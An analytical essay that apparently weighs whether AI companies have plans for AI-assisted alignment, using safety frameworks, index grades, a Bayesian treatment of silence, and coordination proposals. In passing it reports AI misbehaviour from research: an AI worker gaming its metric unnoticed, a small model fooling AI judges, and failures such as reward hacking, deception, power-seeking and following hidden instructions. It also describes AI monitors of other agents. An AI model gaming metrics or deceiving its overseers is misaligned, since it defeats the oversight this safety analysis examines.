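The rules mainly cover how a company should handle a dangerous model. If its next model might be able to copy itself to other servers, the company has to explain how it will test for this, how much of the ability is too much, and what safeguards it will apply. It doesn't have to explain how it will find out why models try to copy themselves, or say whether AI will do that research.

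The EU code comes closest to requiring a plan. Companies that follow it must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and outline the mitigations each tier would need. A company that expected to need AI overseers for its next tier would have some reason to mention them. But ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives more ordinary examples of suitable mitigations, such as filtering training data and releasing a model in stages.

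The EU's AI Office may also know more than the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies must give the office unredacted access to their frameworks but publish summaries only "as necessary". xAI, for example, structured its June 2026 framework around the Code of Practice but left its risk tiers undefined. If xAI has a fuller version, the AI Office should have it.

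### Why a plan might appear elsewhere

The American laws give companies a reason to keep research plans out of their frameworks. Under the RAISE Act, a company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's law has fines of up to $1 million. If OpenAI had put its 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power into a framework under these laws and then fallen short, as people familiar with the team's work said it did, it might have broken the law. The fines are small for companies of this size, but a public case over a broken safety promise would be embarrassing.

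The leading laboratories have set out their main ideas about AI-assisted alignment outside their frameworks. OpenAI made its pledge in a blog post, and Google DeepMind described its approach in a technical paper and later in a recruitment post. Someone who had read only the frameworks would have missed most of what these companies have written on the subject.

Safety frameworks can cover the subject, though. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic promises in its policy to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments. One possible safeguard listed in OpenAI's framework is an AI monitor that supervises other agents.

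A framework is supposed to describe safeguards, and AI oversight can be a safeguard against loss of control. If Microsoft or Amazon already relied on AI overseers for this, its framework would be a natural place to mention them. Their silence about oversight is therefore better evidence that they have no plan than their silence about using AI for alignment research, which may be years away and isn't a safeguard for any particular model.

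### How much silence should change the estimate

Suppose that, before anyone reads its documents, a company has a 30% chance of having a plan for AI-assisted alignment, and that a company with a plan has an 80% chance of publishing it. Out of 100 such companies, 30 would have a plan and 24 would publish it. The other six would be silent, and so would the 70 companies without a plan. Six of the 76 silent companies, or about 8%, would have a plan.

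If companies with a plan published it only 20% of the time, 24 of them would be silent instead of six. The chance that a silent company had a plan would then be 24 in 94, or about 26%. In general:

chance of a plan, given silence = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the initial chance that the company has a plan, and q is the chance that it would publish a plan if it had one. The formula assumes that a company without a plan never publishes one. The table shows the result for other values. All the inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often AI companies publish their alignment plans.

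| Initial chance of a plan | Would publish 5% of the time | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 29% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 49% | 44% | 33% | 17% |

The 5% column is a reasonable guess for frameworks alone. If only one plan in 20 would appear in a framework, finding none there barely lowers the estimated chance that a plan exists, from 30% to 29%.

Looking in more places raises the chance of finding a plan, but by less than it would if the places were independent. Suppose a company with a plan had a 50% chance of mentioning it in research papers and a 50% chance of mentioning it in interviews. If these were independent, only a quarter of such companies would mention it in neither. But a company that has decided to keep its plan secret will probably tell both its researchers and its executives not to discuss it. So if its papers don't mention a plan,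 finding no mention in interviews either adds little evidence that there is none.

Silence is better evidence against a large programme than a small one. Three researchers with a modest budget could work on automated alignment for a year without anyone outside noticing. A programme using a fifth of a company's computing power would be much harder to hide, because hundreds of people would know about it and some of them would leave for other companies.

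### Which assumptions fit which company

Meta fits the 80% column best, because it publishes long safety reports and a great deal of research, and its chief executive writes essays about superintelligence. Meta also answered the Future of Life Institute's question about its plan for AGI with only a link to its framework, which is better evidence than silence. If it had a more relevant document that it was willing to share, this was an obvious time to mention it. Starting from a 30% chance that Meta has a plan, an estimate of 8% or less seems fair.

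If Microsoft had a serious plan for AI-assisted alignment, the chance that it would publish the plan is probably between 50% and 80%. Suleyman writes openly about alignment, and Microsoft AI invited comments on its draft code of conduct, so the company would have little reason to hide a plan. For Amazon the chance is closer to 50%, since it publishes detailed evaluations and papers on safety training but little about its long-term intentions. If we initially put the chance that Amazon has a plan at 30%, its silence would lower that estimate to about 18%.

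Elon Musk often talks about AI safety, so he would probably mention a plan if xAI had one, although the company itself publishes much less. The initial estimate of the chance that xAI has a plan should be lower than 30% anyway, because former employees have described a company with hardly any safety staff. If that estimate starts at 10%, silence lowers it to between 2% and 8%, assuming xAI would have a 20% to 80% chance of publishing a plan if it had one. Musk's openness therefore makes little practical difference.

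DeepSeek fits the 20% column because its staff rarely speak in public and it has published only a summary of its risk policy. Alibaba explains its training methods in some detail but not its long-term safety strategy, which puts it between 20% and 50%. Z.ai says it has an unpublished strategy, so the calculation isn't much use there. It is unclear whether that strategy gives AI any role in alignment.

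All these estimates depend on what counts as a plan. The 30% figure may be too high if a plan has to pass the five-part test, because none of the three leading laboratories has a current public plan that does, and it may be too low if an internal memo about having agents run alignment experiments is enough.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For its Summer 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a 35-question survey. Seven experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas. They graded against absolute standards, so a company couldn't get a good grade just by being better than its rivals. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

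One of the six areas, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It has four indicators: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Grade for existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | D | 40 |
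| OpenAI | D+ | 28 |
| Meta | F | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | 4 |
| xAI | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0 |

The grading scale defines an F as "no credible strategy", with safeguards missing or the company adding to the risk. The panel relied mainly on what companies had published, and the institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy. Z.ai got an F even though it had told the institute about its internal strategy. If readers already think a company is less likely to have a plan because it is silent, lowering that estimate again because it got an F would mostly count the same evidence twice.

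The institute found no explicit strategy at any of the three leading laboratories, so the difference between a D+ and an F also doesn't show which companies have one. Those laboratories scored higher because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers.

The institute also counted each company's papers, using an extended version of Zach Stein-Perlman's list of work that could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. The list includes research on scalable oversight, interpretability and dangerous capabilities, but leaves out model cards and research that focuses on capabilities. These criteria are so narrow that DeepSeek's count is zero, even though the company has published research on AI judges and uses AI judgments to train its models. A low count therefore doesn't mean that a company makes no use of AI feedback, and the counts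 don't measure the quality or size of the papers.

A low paper count affects both inputs to the calculation. A company that has published no safety papers is less likely to have a serious alignment programme, but also less likely to disclose one if it does. If the first effect reduces the initial chance of a programme from 30% to 10%, and the second reduces the publication rate from 80% to 20%, the chance that a silent company has a programme is still 8%. The paper count is a reason to doubt that xAI, DeepSeek or Z.ai has a large research programme, even though silence from a secretive company is weak evidence by itself.

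The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon. It assessed xAI's August 2025 framework, which the company had already replaced in December, and the evidence cutoff came before the June 2026 framework. Neither newer version contains a strategy for aligning superintelligence, so they probably wouldn't have improved xAI's existential safety grade much. DeepSeek's December policy also came too late for this edition. It might improve the company's grade for safety frameworks, but its reported contents don't include an alignment strategy.

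### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

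These scores are low for documents meant to manage catastrophic risks, but AI risk management is young, and Stelling and colleagues compared it with industries that have had decades of practice. They scored whether the documents contained commitments, not whether companies kept them. Their results predate the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2026.

Their most relevant finding is that companies' mitigations for loss of control are "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically list open research directions instead. A company listing research directions could easily add that it hopes to have AI help with the research. Meta's 2026 framework has such a list but doesn't add this, so its silence is somewhat more informative than the legal requirements alone would suggest.

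The study and the index aren't fully independent. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks in its index. Both assessments found the documents weak, but neither could examine what companies keep private.

### Why a company might be silent

Of the common explanations for silence, only secrecy suggests that a company might have a full plan of its own that nobody outside can see. Secrecy is plausible for DeepSeek and less so for Meta or Amazon, whose researchers openly publish ways to use AI in safety training. It also makes hiring alignment researchers harder, because a company has to tell them something about the work. In California, a company that removes a trade secret from its published framework must generally describe what kind of information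 it removed and why, so outsiders should see some sign of a plan removed this way, though not of one that was never in the framework.

Meta's leaders no longer dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, and Musk and Suleyman both take it seriously, so disbelief doesn't explain their companies' silence. DeepSeek's policy also lists loss of control as a risk. Disbelief might still explain Alibaba's silence, since its chief executive gave a speech describing a path to self-improving AI with no stage for alignment, but that omission is weak evidence.

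A late start is a more convincing explanation for the silence of Meta and Microsoft, which both set up their superintelligence teams in 2025. A new team trying to catch up may put off research that becomes useful only with much stronger models. But Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, the same month that OpenAI announced its alignment pledge, so xAI has had since then to make its own. And by 2024, Meta's researchers were already publishing work on models that judge their own answers. Starting late is also less of an excuse than it was, because newcomers can now build on published experiments in automated alignment research.

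Some companies may expect to rely on others, as Microsoft could with OpenAI, and see no need for a separate plan.

Others may doubt that AI can do alignment research. They would have good reason to, since a small model fooled the AI judges in Meta's own experiment, but none of these companies has publicly given this as its reason. At Meta, Wang expects that AI will be able to do it. A company with such doubts would also need more people to do the research, and Meta's nine safety papers in more than three years don't suggest a large human effort on these risks.

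The best explanation for the American companies' silence may be that their leaders prefer other solutions. Zuckerberg wants many competing agents, Suleyman wants systems with limited autonomy, and Musk wants an AI that seeks the truth. A leader who already favours one solution is less likely to fund a programme in which AI looks for another. But each approach depends on making a model reliably do what its developers intend, and none of the three has explained how to do that.

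## What does the silence mean for the industry's strategy?

The silence would do little harm if a few laboratories solved alignment and everyone else copied them. Dario Amodei founded Anthropic partly in the hope that this would happen. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company publishes safety methods and others adopt them. For that to work, the leading laboratories have to publish their methods, the methods have to work on other companies' models, and those companies have to be willing to pay for using them.

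### Are the methods public?

Much of the research on AI-assisted alignment is public. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Claude agents fixed known alignment failures, came with its code and benchmarks. So did *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In that experiment, agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Developers also use each other's tools. For example, xAI built its audit of Grok 4.20 on Anthropic's Petri.

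AI labs publish less about how they train the models they sell. A rival can read Anthropic's papers and still not know which methods Anthropic uses on Claude, what order it uses them in, or which ones it tried and dropped.

### Do they work on other companies' models?

Chen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that they can, because its agents worked almost entirely on models that Anthropic didn't make.

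| Developer | Small model | Failures the agents worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy, reward hacking, obeying instructions hidden in data |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks, privacy violations |
| Meta | Llama-3.2-3B | Power-seeking, unsupported claims |
| Google | Gemma-2-2B | Deception |
| Ai2, a nonprofit | Olmo-3-7B | Social bias, hiding uncertainty |

The best methods also carried over to larger models. In a separate test, 12 agents worked for a week on Z.ai's GLM-4-32B and another 12 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and both groups reduced all ten failures at once. Neither Alibaba nor Z.ai has published a plan for AI-assisted alignment, but both could use these results now.

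The agents didn't make the other models imitate Claude. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods trained the target model on its own output. To reduce sycophancy, for example, an agent could ask a model a factual question neutrally, keep the correct answer, and train the model to give the same answer to a user who insists on the wrong one. Anthropic wants to stop rivals from training on Claude's output, and Willison (2026) quotes its call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If alignment could spread only by imitation, such a crackdown would also stop it from spreading.

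In the test closest to a frontier product, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

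Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap for a company that wants to adopt the methods. Meta could train a model not to be sycophantic, spend two months training it to write software, and find that the sycophancy had come back.

### Would other companies pay the cost?

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, excluding processors and AI reviewers. That is less than a day's pay for a human researcher at the $150 an hour the study offered. The agents also did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. A company with few alignment researchers could therefore make some progress with public code and a Claude subscription.

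The strategy would stall where no benchmark exists. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best because every attempt got a score. Without a score, someone has to decide which research is worth doing, and current models are poor at this.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

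With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might well improve the scores. But being good at other work doesn't seem to be enough, since Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

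A company can easily copy fixes for known failures, but it still needs people who can recognise new ones. xAI has lost most of its safety staff, so it is poorly equipped to recognise new failures.

Companies also have to want the fixes. Amodei tries to encourage this partly through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work on Meta, which competes for the same researchers. It should work less well on xAI, whose owner dismissed the idea of a safety department, or on Chinese companies that hire mostly from a different pool.

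Public comparison also helps, because companies have less reason to fix a failure that no public test would reveal. After Muse Spark did poorly on the Agentic Misalignment test, Meta's next model did far better.

### The least prepared developer

Even if most companies adopt good methods, one capable developer that doesn't may be enough for a disaster. If the developers' risks are independent, then:

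chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each p is one developer's chance of causing a disaster. If eight developers each have a 5% chance, the total risk is 34%. If published methods cut the risk to 1% for seven of them and the eighth ignores the methods, the total falls to about 11%. But if the eighth is reckless and has a 20% chance, the total is 25%, and further improvement by the other seven can't bring it below 20%.

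These figures are invented, but they show why both sides can be partly right. Copying can remove most of the risk even when one company refuses to take part, as long as that company isn't much more dangerous than the others were before copying.

Amodei suggests, more optimistically, that well-built AI may be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If so, a disaster at one company need not become a disaster for everyone. This depends on the careful developers staying ahead and noticing the problem in time. A careless developer that uses its most capable model only internally might give them little warning.

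Open-weight models are a harder case. In the experiment above, about half an hour of training on one processor made a small model safer. Training can also make a model less safe, and anyone with the weights can do it. If Alibaba or DeepSeek adopted every published method, the benefit would last only in copies that users did not modify. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise.

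Many companies still support open weights. Willison describes a letter defending them that Microsoft led and Amazon signed. Anthropic didn't sign, but it says it has never called for a ban on them. Alignment researchers also use open models, as the table above shows, so a ban would hinder their work.

A company could also automate its capability research first and turn to alignment later. Lermen (2026) cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. He also cites Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research without any human involvement will exist by the end of 2028.

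If a company in this position switches its agents to alignment only when it needs to, work by Chen and colleagues suggests they may be too slow. The researchers' fixes took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Five agents trying 150 methods need 15 hours of training if each method takes half an hour, but 90 days if each takes three days. Capability research often gets quicker feedback, so the company's models could improve several times before its alignment agents finished one search.

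Public code would help such a company catch up, but mainly on failures that someone else has already found and measured.

### Could a partner's work stand in for a plan?

Microsoft and Amazon each have close ties to a laboratory that does a lot of alignment research. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first.

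At least some terms of the 2025 agreement have since changed. It allowed outside developers to access OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement offers that model through Amazon's cloud as well. If Microsoft still has the research rights, they are the closest substitute any of these companies has for its own alignment programme, because they could include methods that OpenAI hasn't published. However, under those terms the rights would end once OpenAI had built AGI, which is when Microsoft would need them most.

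Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells Claude to cloud customers. The terms Amazon has announced don't appear to give it access to Anthropic's unpublished training methods. Amazon can use Claude to run alignment experiments, as can any other paying customer.

A partnership would come closest to replacing a company's own alignment plan if Microsoft or Amazon left the most capable models to its partner. If Amazon built only less capable Nova models and sold Claude for harder work, Anthropic's alignment research would address most of the risk. But Microsoft now trains its own reasoning models, so it would still have to adapt OpenAI's methods to them and check the results.

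The partners' own public plans are also incomplete. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have said that it is relying on its partner for AI-assisted alignment, so outsiders can't tell whether such reliance is a strategy or just a possibility.

### If AI can't do alignment research

Some researchers doubt that automated alignment research will work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that the results could look convincing but contain critical errors, even if no AI sabotages the research. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so researchers and their AI systems could miss the same mistake. A developer that finds no solution at least knows it has failed, but one that misses an error could release a dangerous model because it believes the model is safe.

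Early experience with automated research supports some caution. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact. In one, a researcher did not notice that an AI worker was gaming its metric. The post still argues that alignment may need automation to keep pace with AI's research abilities, and calls for better tools to inspect the work.

If the sceptics are right, these companies lose nothing by staying silent about AI-assisted alignment and might do some good by staying out of it. The calculation above assumed that each developer's risk was independent, but seven companies that copied the same flawed method could all fail for the same reason. An industry with several different approaches would be more likely to notice the flaw.

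The silent companies would need a real alternative to get that benefit, and the approaches that Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Musk prefer are not yet complete enough to be one. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that human researchers are slow and few, so they may not be able to do the alignment research if it takes a lot of work. If AI can't do it either, companies would have to avoid building systems they can't align, or build them slowly enough for human researchers to keep up. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

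### What coordination could supply

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and that xAI was conspicuously missing.

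akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. All other employers together had 18, including at least one person each from Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's signatories included its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Summer Yue, who holds the post of Director of Alignment and Risk that Meta's framework describes. The person responsible for assessing Meta's risks therefore wants the option of a slowdown, while Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated one.

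In September, Amodei went further and argued for slowing capability development so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. According to VandeHei and Allen, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

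The 60-day wait would give a company time for alignment work but wouldn't require any, so a company with no alignment programme could just let the time pass. Chen and colleagues' agents needed at most two days per failure, so a company could run 30 such searches one after another in 60 days.

A proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would require more of developers. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and each would have to prove its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. A developer with no method for aligning its next model should fail that test, but nobody yet knows what would count as proof for a system people can't check.

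David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. This is a fair worry about start-ups, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can easily afford an audit. Critics can also reasonably ask whether the advocates will slow down themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cites a group that found the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

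Companies made a weaker, voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government is considering whether to make the accord binding. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

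| Developer | July letter | White House accord | Amodei's November proposals | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 62 early signatories, but no known endorsement by the company | Signed | Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September | Covered |
| xAI | Conspicuously missing | Signed | Musk backed the direction of Amodei's September essay | Covered |
| Microsoft | At least one signatory | Attended, did not sign | Suleyman says there is "no path forward without regulation" | Probably covered |
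| Amazon | At least one signatory | Attended, did not sign | No known position | Probably covered |
| Main Chinese developers | No known endorsement | Did not sign | No known position | Hard to enforce |

The state laws are the only binding measures in the table. They apply to large developers whose models take more than a set amount of computing power to train, but they don't require alignment research.

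Evaluators embedded in these companies could find out more. Anthropic has given METR staff access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. An evaluator inside xAI could ask who works on scalable oversight and read their results. That would answer within a week the questions its framework leaves open. None of the companies in the table appears to have given an evaluator this kind of access. Microsoft and xAI have made a narrower agreement to share early versions of their models with US government testers, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Testers with access only to the model can measure how it behaves, but they won't learn how the company plans to align the next one.

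American rules would do little about a Chinese developer that started automating its research. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the two governments' steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't require DeepSeek or Alibaba to plan how to prevent one.
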